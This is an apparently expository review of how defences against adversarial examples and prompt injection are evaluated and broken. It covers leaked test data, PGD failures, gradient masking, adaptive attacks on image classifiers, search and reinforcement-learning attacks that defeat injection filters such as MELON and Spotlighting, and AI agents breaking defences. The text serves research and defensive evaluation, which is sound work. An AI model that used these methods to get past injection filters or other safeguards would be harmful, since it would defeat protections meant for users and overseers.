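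Memorised attacks do not explain the gap. The 95.1% covers only attacks that Liu did not find in the training data, and including the others raises it only to 97.9%. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, another public set, but as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in product names within simulated shop records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. The comparison is rough because so few instructions were new, but training on the wording gave no visible advantage. PIGuard seems to have benefited from training on the same kinds of documents, with attacks inserted in the same way.

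Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar effect across 18 data sets of harmful and harmless prompts. His detectors read a language model's internal activations. He measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With the usual shuffled split, the AUC for one model was 0.996. When he held out each data set in turn for testing, it fell to 0.912. This means the detector ranked the harmless prompt above the attack in about 9% of pairs, up from 0.4%.

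Fomin merged two closely related data sets for this test, leaving 17. Of these, 11 contained only attacks or only harmless text, including the Enron emails, so recognising the source was often enough to give the right answer. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. However, data sets containing both attacks and harmless text also had large gaps, so single-label sets don't fully explain the gaps.

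### Many attacks, few ideas

A large collection can also consist mostly of variations on a few techniques. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two tools that learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Both tools attacked an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

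The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection to resist injections. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attack methods absent from the training. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it. Both tools' mechanisms for encouraging variety respond to differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

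To test this explanation, the team used a language model to describe the technique behind each successful injection, and combined the descriptions into a dictionary. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off near 0.20 as it kept attacking Qwen3-4B. PISmith's grade stagnated or fell after the first two rounds. A new tool that the team rewarded for finding new techniques reached about 0.60.

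Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, wrote that more training attacks left agents easier to hijack. He also noted that the test was small. The two rates correspond to 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four settings tested, which combined two models with two training methods, but outside the main comparison the differences were only one or two tasks.

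The experiment also compared collections from two different tools, not two sizes of collection from the same tool, so it doesn't show that adding injections to a collection does harm. The copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed fewer ordinary tasks, 55% compared with 61%, so part of its resistance may come from doing less overall. The results do support the narrower conclusion that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many weaknesses a collection covers. This applies to test sets as well as training sets.

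### Why past attacks do not represent future ones

Attackers respond to the defence, as Biggio, Fumera and Roli pointed out. So even a test collection that had no duplicates, errors or leaks and contained every attack technique used so far would not predict how often attacks will succeed.

A filter might always catch 19 of 20 known techniques and never catch the other one. If past attackers used all 20 equally often, the filter stops 95% of the attacks in the test. But if new attackers try each technique and then use only the one that works, the filter stops none of their later attacks. A larger sample would not have revealed this, because it would still only measure attackers who don't adapt to the filter. Increasing the test from 1,000 attacks to 100,000 only reduces the margin of error on the 95% figure from about 1.4 percentage points to about 0.14.

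In symbols, let f be the defence and let S(f, x) equal 1 if attack x succeeds against it and 0 otherwise. The test estimates the first of these averages, while the defender will face the second:

average of S(f, x) over x drawn from D_past

average of S(f, x) over x drawn from D_f

D_past is the mixture of attacks in the collection, and D_f is the mixture that attackers choose in response to the defence f. More data improves only the estimate of D_past, because D_f does not exist until attackers have a defence to respond to.

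Some attackers don't adapt. If 68% of the phishing emails that Gmail blocks are different each day, about a third are repeats. Old attacks are therefore useful for checking that a system stops people who reuse them, but attacks rebuilt for a particular defence (covered in a later section) often get past it when old ones fail.

### Remedies and their costs

Time-ordered splits prevent a detector from training on data newer than its test data, but they require reliable dates and labels. Antivirus programs take about a year to settle on whether an app is malicious, which is one reason *TESSERACT*, by Pendlebury and colleagues, used no apps from after 2016. The method therefore tends to leave out the newest attacks. *TESSERACT* also excluded apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 13% of the collection it drew from. Arp and colleagues warn that removing uncertain cases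 from test data introduces its own bias.

When dates are missing, a tester can hold out a whole data set, as Fomin did. This requires many independent data sets, and the result still depends on how closely the held-out set resembles the others.

Removing duplicates requires deciding what counts as a duplicate. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) checks whether documents in one source share a run of 7 or 13 tokens with documents in the others, and also compares their meaning at similarity thresholds of 0.70 and 0.85. A high similarity threshold leaves paraphrases in, while a low one may delete attacks that differ in an important detail. Grouping attacks by technique, as He and colleagues did, is more relevant to coverage but relies on a language model's judgement.

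Removing duplicates also discards information about how often people use each attack. In the email contest described earlier, Abdelnabi and colleagues received 461,640 submissions, more than twice the number of distinct prompts, partly because contestants tried the same prompt against several defences. The distinct prompts are better for judging variety, but the repeats show which prompts contestants thought worth trying again. An evaluator can keep both kinds of information by reporting results for each technique as well as the overall rate.

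**Regenerated content** makes it less likely that a model was trained on the exact test items. For *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of injection detectors, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each harmless prompt from public collections up to three times, and a filter removed near-duplicates. Each new version kept the original's label without a thorough human check, so some labels may be wrong. If a model rewrites only the harmless examples, a detector could also learn to recognise that model's style instead of the attacks themselves. Paraphrasing an attack does not change the technique behind it or the kind of document that contains it, which seems to have mattered most for PIGuard.

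New or private test items are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial security product, says that public injection sets are almost certainly in the training data of modern detectors, and proposes testing on attacks created after the detectors were trained. Later models may train on those attacks too, so the evaluator has to keep replacing them.

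If the test items stay secret, outsiders can't reproduce the result or look for mistakes. Researchers found the faulty flows in CIC-IDS2017 and the repeated requests in AdvBench because both sets were public. The items are also hard to keep secret, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the prompts to the company that runs it. Publishing the items after the test would let others check them, but the next test would then need new ones. A change in the score could then come from the new items instead of the system.

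## How a weak attack is mistaken for a strong defence

Even with a clear threat model and good test inputs, the tester has to find the changes that cause errors. For image classifiers, a program searches for these changes, starting from ordinary pictures. A failed attack does not prove that a system is secure, and many published defences looked strong only because the search missed the changes that break them.

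### Projected gradient descent

The most common search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 network. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. PGD tries to make the loss as large as possible by repeating one update:

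xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label, L is the loss, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π is the projection described in step 4.

1. Pick a random starting point within the perturbation budget ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss.
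3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region: if a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, return it to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from new random points, and count the picture as broken if any run changes the model's answer to a wrong one.

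Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. If the pixel starts at 0.525, an upward step takes it to 0.535, and the projection returns it to 0.53. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used fairly typical settings of 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and three restarts.

A single step of size ε from the original input is the best possible attack on the linear classifier described earlier, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input changes, so PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It can still get stuck at a point where every small move lowers the loss, even though a different change to the input would raise the loss more.

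### How the search fails

Some attacks fail because of their settings. A search with too few steps stops too early, and one with too large a step can overshoot the best point (Pintor, 2025, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments*). *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) retested a defence that combines several deliberately varied networks. The defence's developers had attacked it with 10 steps of PGD, which left 48% accuracy, but with 100 steps accuracy fell to 0%.

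Giving an attack more steps doesn't always make it much stronger. For a network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9%. That figure comes from 1,000 images, so its margin of error is about three percentage points, but it suggests that single runs had been getting stuck.

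Bugs in an attack's code can hide successes that the search has already reached. Pintor's team found that PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last picture of each run. If the search fooled the model at step 30 but ended at step 50 on a picture the model classified correctly, the library reported a failure.

Gradient masking hides the signal that gradient attacks follow without removing the weakness. A component that rounds its input has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no direction from it. A random component gives a different direction each time. Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that it happens in heavily quantised networks, which developers have compressed by rounding their numbers so that they run on small devices.

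PGD usually gives no error message in any of these cases. It finishes normally, and the tester sees a high accuracy.

### A worked case

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the correct class a score 2 points above the wrong one. If g is this gap, the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), or 88%. The cross-entropy loss and its slope are:

L = log(1 + e^(−g))

dL/dg = −1/(1 + e^g)

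At g = 2 the slope is about −0.12. PGD traces this slope back through the network to find how each pixel affects the loss.

Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 doesn't change which score is higher, so the model makes the same decision on every picture and its true robust accuracy stays the same. But the gap is now 200, and the slope is about −10^(−87). The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can store is about 10^(−45), so the computer rounds the slope to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its random starting point. The tester is then only adding random noise, which is a very poor test of security.

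The tester can restore the attack by using the score difference as the loss:

L = (score of the wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

This loss equals −g, so its slope with respect to the gap g is −1, however large g is. Multiplying the scores by 100 makes the pixel gradients 100 times larger, but PGD keeps only their signs. It therefore takes the same steps as on the original model if it starts from the same point.

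### Distillation and the ten detectors

Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a training method that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed. It trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their scores by a constant called the temperature, often 100. The second network learns much larger scores so that it can give confident answers despite the division, and it keeps those scores when the division is removed after training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added up the absolute values of the scores for each picture and got an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

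Papernot's team reported that attack success on handwritten digits fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. Because a higher temperature produces larger scores and smaller gradients, a failing attack would show the same steady trend, even though the trend looks like good evidence that the defence works.

Carlini and Wagner made three small changes to the attack, including dividing the scores by the temperature before computing the gradient. Its success rate against distilled networks rose from 0.45% to 96.4%. The modified attack also succeeded on 86% of pictures against an ordinary network. They say this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

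Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built attacks based on the score difference. These succeeded on every picture they tried, with or without distillation. However, an older method that takes a single gradient step still failed after the same correction for temperature, and they could not explain why.

By then, other researchers were trying to detect attacked pictures and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors and evaded them all. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets. One detector, a digit classifier with an extra class for attacked pictures, caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with the extra class included, every attempt succeeded, and the average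 change to the picture was only about 10% larger than for the unprotected network.

The choice of loss also mattered. When the detector was a separate network, the attack had to fool both it and the classifier while keeping the change small. If the loss varies over several orders of magnitude, no fixed weighting can balance these aims, and the search fails. Carlini and Wagner therefore combined the two networks' scores into a function that was mostly linear. They warn that the most obvious loss often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

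### The defences of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Three examples show the different causes:

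| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with training on attacked pictures | Each pixel value becomes a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | The picture's size and position change at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long chain of calculations cleans the picture first | 46% | 9% |

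For components that return something close to their input, Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence forwards but computed the gradient as if the component had left the picture unchanged. If g is the component and f is the rest of the network,

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

They called the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It also works for other step-like components if the tester can find a smooth function that resembles them. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. The developers of random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as "computationally impossible".

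The developers' own results for thermometer encoding contained a warning sign. Their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but attacks copied over from a different network left only 67%. Adding the encoding to training on attacked pictures also lowered accuracy, from nearly 50% to 30%. Mądry and colleagues had used that training without the encoding, and their method was one of the two defences whose claims survived the new attacks.

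### Sabre

Expert reviewers were still failing to notice masked gradients in 2024. Sabre is a filter that cleans a picture before a network classifies it. Its developers, Diallo and Patras, claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at ε = 8/255, and a leading security conference accepted their paper.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found that the defence's test code applied BPDA, a tool for overcoming gradient masking, to a filter that already had a usable gradient. BPDA replaced that gradient with a worse one, which caused gradient masking. When Carlini changed one line to remove BPDA, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

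The developers released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each one:

- **Version two** rounded the pixels with a function that was meant to be smooth, but its slope pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Applying BPDA, this time where it was needed, raised attack success on CIFAR-10 to 100%, though on a model that Carlini had trained himself.
- **Version three** rounded to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and the accuracy appear to be 90%. Carlini switched the rounding off during the search and back on for the final scoring, and accuracy fell to 0%.
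- **Version four** became more accurate under PGD, reaching 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded against version two of Sabre only 21% of the time. But this version rounded every pixel to black or white, and an earlier study had found that such rounding alone limits attack success to 13%. The rounding was protecting the digits, and Sabre's filter seems to have added nothing.

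### Checks that expose a weak attack

Reviewers could have spotted the problem without running any code, because several of Sabre's reported results were impossible for a properly working attack. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist and images from the paper, and the model identified two of these results. The most useful checks are based on what an attacker is allowed to do.

**A larger budget must not lower the success rate.** Every change allowed at a budget of 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the best attack at 8/255 is at least as good. Leaving the picture unchanged is also allowed, so accuracy under the best attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy. On spoken commands, Sabre's accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD, so the attack was less effective than leaving the inputs unchanged.

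**An attack with an unlimited budget must always succeed.** The attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. Even a budget of 0.5 should be enough to make a classifier useless. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so changing each one by at most 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square. The classifier then gives every picture the same answer, and with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be at most 10%. Sabre's developers reported about 93% at that budget.

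**White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones.** An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack. If a black-box attack does better, as with thermometer encoding, the white-box attack is probably following a misleading gradient. The same reasoning applies to random noise and single-step attacks, neither of which should beat a full gradient search.

Sabre's developers replied that their filter removes more when the input is noisier, and that this is why attacks raised accuracy. They accepted the argument about the grey square in theory, but said that no attack method is guaranteed to find it. Both replies may describe what happened in their tests, but a real attacker could submit the unaltered input or the grey square directly. The developers also said that random noise and black-box attacks were outside their threat model. Carlini answered that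 an attacker who can compute a gradient can also choose not to use it.

These checks come from a longer list in the guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The list also includes doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed, trying at least ten random starting points, and comparing attacks picture by picture instead of by their averages. Each item would have exposed a flaw in several real evaluations. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some useless defences would pass all of it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences published after the guidelines and found that their robustness had also been overstated.

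### What a passed check is worth

A failed check proves that the attack missed something, but an attack can pass a check and still miss many possible successes. For example, an attack that finds half of the possible successes at every limited budget and all of them at an unlimited one would pass the first two checks, even though its success rate at 8/255 would be half what it should be.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) describe a real example in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network, which its developers reported showed none of five common signs of masking. At a budget of 4/255, ten steps of PGD left an ordinary trained network with 50.9% accuracy and the noisy version with 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy version's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that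 of the ordinary network. The defence probably showed none of the signs because a noisy gradient still points roughly the right way. More steps and larger budgets therefore still help the attack, but not as much as they should.

*Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor and colleagues, looks for faults in the search itself:

| Failure | How the program detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Use BPDA |
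| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 nearby points | Average over random draws |
| Lost success | The run fooled the model but returned a harmless picture | Return the best picture found |
| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the run's total improvement came in its last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a simplified copy but not the real system | Include the whole defence |
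| Dead end | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

They applied this to seven published defences, using 100 test inputs for each. The defences had kept between 32% and 95% accuracy under the original attacks, but kept at most 9% under the corrected ones. None of the indicators reacted to two networks that earlier researchers had tested properly. The trial favoured the method, because other researchers had already broken most of the chosen defences. The last two remedies still need a person to design them.

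The team then tested six respected models with attacks from AutoAttack, a standard suite. Every model triggered the dead-end warning on at least two of the ten pictures checked, and the team concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. This result is a reasonable ground for doubting the attacks, but it doesn't show how many more errors a better attack would find within the normal budget.

### Can the checks be trusted in 2026?

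*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, found no single procedure for detecting gradient masking across ordinary, random, multimodal and agent systems. It also describes a newer source of wrong gradients in defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Researchers have since released a tool that computes those gradients correctly.

Some researchers still treat passed checks as evidence that a defence works. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents a randomised defence for CIFAR-10 that kept 81.8% accuracy under a black-box attack and 76.6% under a gradient-based one. The gradient-based attack was more effective, as expected. But Carlini and colleagues had warned that black-box attacks perform poorly on randomised models, so even a weak gradient-based attack might be more effective than a black-box one.

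The same work reports that accuracy kept falling as PGD took more steps, up to 100, and treats this as a sign of useful gradients. That may be right, but a continuing fall also means that the search hasn't finished, so the 2019 guidelines recommend adding steps until accuracy stops falling.

*Fluently Lying* (2026) makes a similar argument about an object detector. White-box attacks strongly affected the detector, while attacks developed on other models had almost no effect, and the study takes this as evidence against masking. But attacks developed on poorly matched models would also have little effect. The study leaves black-box attacks that query the detector itself to future work.

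A check can also be impossible to fail. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of experimental quantum machine-learning models, requires four checks before it accepts a claim of robustness, and all 50 cases passed. One check required that the attack's loss never fall as the budget grew. The audit applied it to curves that carry the best attack from each smaller budget forward to the larger ones, so the loss could not fall. In the separate attack runs behind the curves, the loss rose steadily in only 35 of 40 cases. Carrying attacks forward is correct for calculating a score, because a smaller change is still allowed under a larger budget. The separate runs, which the audit also reports, are more informative for checking how well the attack search worked.

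Durgule tested whether the path of the search shows how robust a model is. He trained small networks to recognise pictures of clothing, two of them on attacked pictures, and recorded PGD's progress on 3,000 pictures for each. The two networks trained on attacked pictures differed substantially in robust accuracy, but their loss curves and the steadiness of their gradients looked similar. The number of steps before the first error distinguished them better, partly because the pictures that PGD never breaks are the ones that count towards robust accuracy. Smooth progress may therefore show that the search is running properly, but it is a poor guide to how robust the model is.

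Showing that the attack succeeds where a weakness is known to exist gives better evidence. Carlini and colleagues recommend running it on a similar but undefended model and on models built to be insecure. If the defence contains a component such as rounding, they advise adding that component to the undefended model and attacking it again. In the worked case above, multiplying the scores by 100 can't change any decision, so if adding that step stops the attack from working, the attack is at fault. Other components may give some real protection, as rounding did for handwritten digits, so the attack could fail because of that protection or because the attack is weak. The tester then has to work out how the component interferes with the search and design an attack that gets around it.

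## Attacks rebuilt for each defence

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker starts only once the defence is fully specified, and that only the threat model limits what the attacker may do. Almost no new image defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020.

Florian Tramèr and three co-authors then checked how reliable these tests were in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had already been through an adaptive test, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most gave no more protection than a baseline model. The developers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

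Tramèr's team chose the thirteen defences for variety, so breaking all of them does not establish a failure rate for the whole literature. But it does show that the label "adaptive" guarantees little. Developers had commonly reused an attack that broke an older defence without considering how the new defence differed. Tramèr's team built stronger attacks using only techniques that were already well known.

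### How an attacker builds one

Tramèr's team began by reading each paper, then the code, for reasons why the defence might still fail. The aim is to find the step the defence depends on. A complicated defence often has only one or two parts that matter, and attacking those can be simpler and stronger than attacking everything at once.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, changes the network so that each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which values are kept, and this masks the gradient, as the developers intended. An attacker who knows this can switch to a search that doesn't need gradients, such as comparing the model's scores on many slightly different pictures. Tramèr's team list this defence among those where the choice of search method mattered.

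Next, the attacker chooses an objective, the number that the search will try to raise. Suppose a defence consists of a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. Let a be the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, so that the classifier is fooled when a is above zero. Let b be the detector's threshold minus its alarm score, so that the picture gets through when b is above zero. The attack needs both. An obvious objective is the sum a + b, but consider two candidate pictures:

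| | a | b | a + b | Smaller of a and b | Does the attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 9 | −2 | 7 | −2 | No, the detector rejects it |
| Picture 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

A perfect search for the largest sum returns picture 1, so the tester concludes that the defence held. A search for the largest value of min(a, b) returns picture 2. Tramèr's team found many evaluations in which even a perfect search could fail because a higher score did not mean a better attack. This problem differs from gradient masking, and more computing time does not fix it.

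Another objective works well against detectors. The attacker picks an ordinary picture from another class and changes the attacked picture until the two produce similar values at an inner layer of the network. A detector that looks for unusual values at that layer then has little evidence of the attack.

The attacker runs the search, studies the failures, revises the objective and tries again. Tramèr's team kept every attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when the simple version failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails. All their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried.

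### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, they mostly tested their defences with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose search programs given little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how many weaknesses these tests had missed by attacking twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

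They used four kinds of attacker, which all ran the same loop: propose texts, score what each one does, keep the most promising, and use those to propose better ones.

- **Gradients.** A program uses the model's gradient to decide which tokens to replace. Text changes in whole tokens, so the gradient is a much poorer guide than it is for pixels. The team used this method on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds. Training then adjusts the model's weights towards whatever scored well.
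- **Search.** One language model rewrites earlier attempts, another rates the results from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best. Each search had up to 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 contestants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team chose the attack they expected to work best. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the twelve defences, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

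Training on known attacks gave little protection. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on every test case against Circuit Breakers, which aims to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ, which aims to stop injections. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, while the search attack reached 96%. Against RPO, an optimised prompt meant to block jailbreaks, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

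The results for MELON show most clearly how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injected instruction. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, even without any information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. Once the team supplied a description of MELON, the search quickly produced injections that depend on which task the agent is doing, and success rose to 95%.

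The study's most quoted comparison concerns two defences that only change the prompt. Spotlighting puts special markers around part of the text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% under static attacks and above 95% under their search. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which let through only 5% of the static attacks with no added defence. Results for two ordinary commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, give a fuller picture:

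| Added defence | Gemini, static attack | Gemini, search | Gemini, ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
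| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

Spotlighting barely helped on Gemini, even against the static attack. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack with or without a defence, so a static test on that model can't show whether a defence works. PIGuard stopped all the static attacks on Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

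The last column shows a less bleak result than the headline: spotlighting cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That drop is larger than chance would usually produce on 80 scenarios, although the results of single searches vary a lot. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would bring high success rates on GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

They also warn against ranking the defences by these scores. Each defence faced the benchmark from its own paper, sometimes with additions, so scores of 98% and 71% may come from quite different tasks. They set no limit on the attacker's resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. The results are therefore not much help to a company choosing between two imperfect filters.

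Nasr and colleagues did not test systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted content. Injected text can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. They say that these systems suit fewer tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Their study is evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising or ignoring an attack, but it doesn't show how well a design that limits what injected text can do would resist attack.

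### What people find that programs miss

Automated attacks on image classifiers work far better than anything a person could draw by hand. In most other areas of computer security, people use tools, but human ingenuity finds the best attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that the same is true for language models.

Their contest and their search program shared 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every one of these, while the program succeeded in 69%. The contestants did not know that there might be a defence, but they could watch the agent's actions and adjust their attacks.

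Much of this advantage came from the number of contestants. There were hundreds of them, and a scenario counted as broken if any one of them broke it, whereas the program had only one run per scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it did. A fairer comparison would give the program many independent runs, which would probably improve its results considerably.

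A contest is good at showing that a weakness exists, but the share of submissions that succeed is hard to interpret because it depends on who enters each challenge, how skilled they are and how often they resubmit an attack that already works. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut that share from 11.1% to 0.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, contestants succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), though Spotlighting probably did not make the model weaker.

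Companies still pay for this kind of testing. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for attacks on models from leading AI companies, with a new focus on agents.

### How much comes from tailoring

When attack success rises from 1% to 99%, the new attack is usually both stronger in general and tailored to the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of the rise came from the attack's general strength, since the same kind of search succeeded every time on the undefended model.

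Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, give a way to separate the two. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, using 100 cases from InjecAgent. Each attack added a string to the injected instruction, and the objective for choosing that string depended on the defence:

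| Defence | Objective of the attack |
|---|---|
| Two detectors, one of them a prompted language model | Redirect the agent and also make the detector answer "safe" |
| A filter that blocks improbable text | Redirect the agent with text that stays plausible |
| A paraphraser that rewrites incoming text | Find text that still works after rewriting |
| Warnings, delimiters, a repeated request, or extra training | Redirect the defended agent directly |

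Every attack succeeded more than half the time. But static attacks on the Llama agent had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence at all, so evading the defences can't account for the whole increase. For two defences, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings that they had optimised against the undefended agent:

| Defence and agent | String made for the undefended agent | String made for this defence |
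|---|---|---|
| Plausibility filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Plausibility filter, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphraser, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphraser, Llama | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from optimised attacks, so the gap of 26 to 52 percentage points is a better measure of what tailoring adds. When the team tried every string against each defence, the most effective was usually the one made for that defence. This is direct evidence that borrowing an attack from an older paper, as the developers in 2020 often did, makes a new defence look better than it is.

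The attackers in this study had the weights of the agent and the detectors, and the two models were weak even for 2025. The strings controlled only the agent's next action, so they helped little with the second step of a theft, in which the agent has to send the data out. Zhan and colleagues attacked one defence at a time and note that combining defences could be stronger.

### Can AI do the attacker's work?

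In 2020 Tramèr's team concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested. That is a good reason not to rely on one fixed program, but an AI agent can read each defence's code and write a new attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break image defences. It includes 51 working implementations from published research and 24 from a self-study course whose code is deliberately easy to analyse. For each defence, the agent receives the code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change them, and has to return altered pictures. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its ordinary level. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the published defences.

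The exercises were a poor guide to how well models break real defences. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4, scored similarly on the exercises (75% and 79%) but broke 13% and 30% of the real defences.

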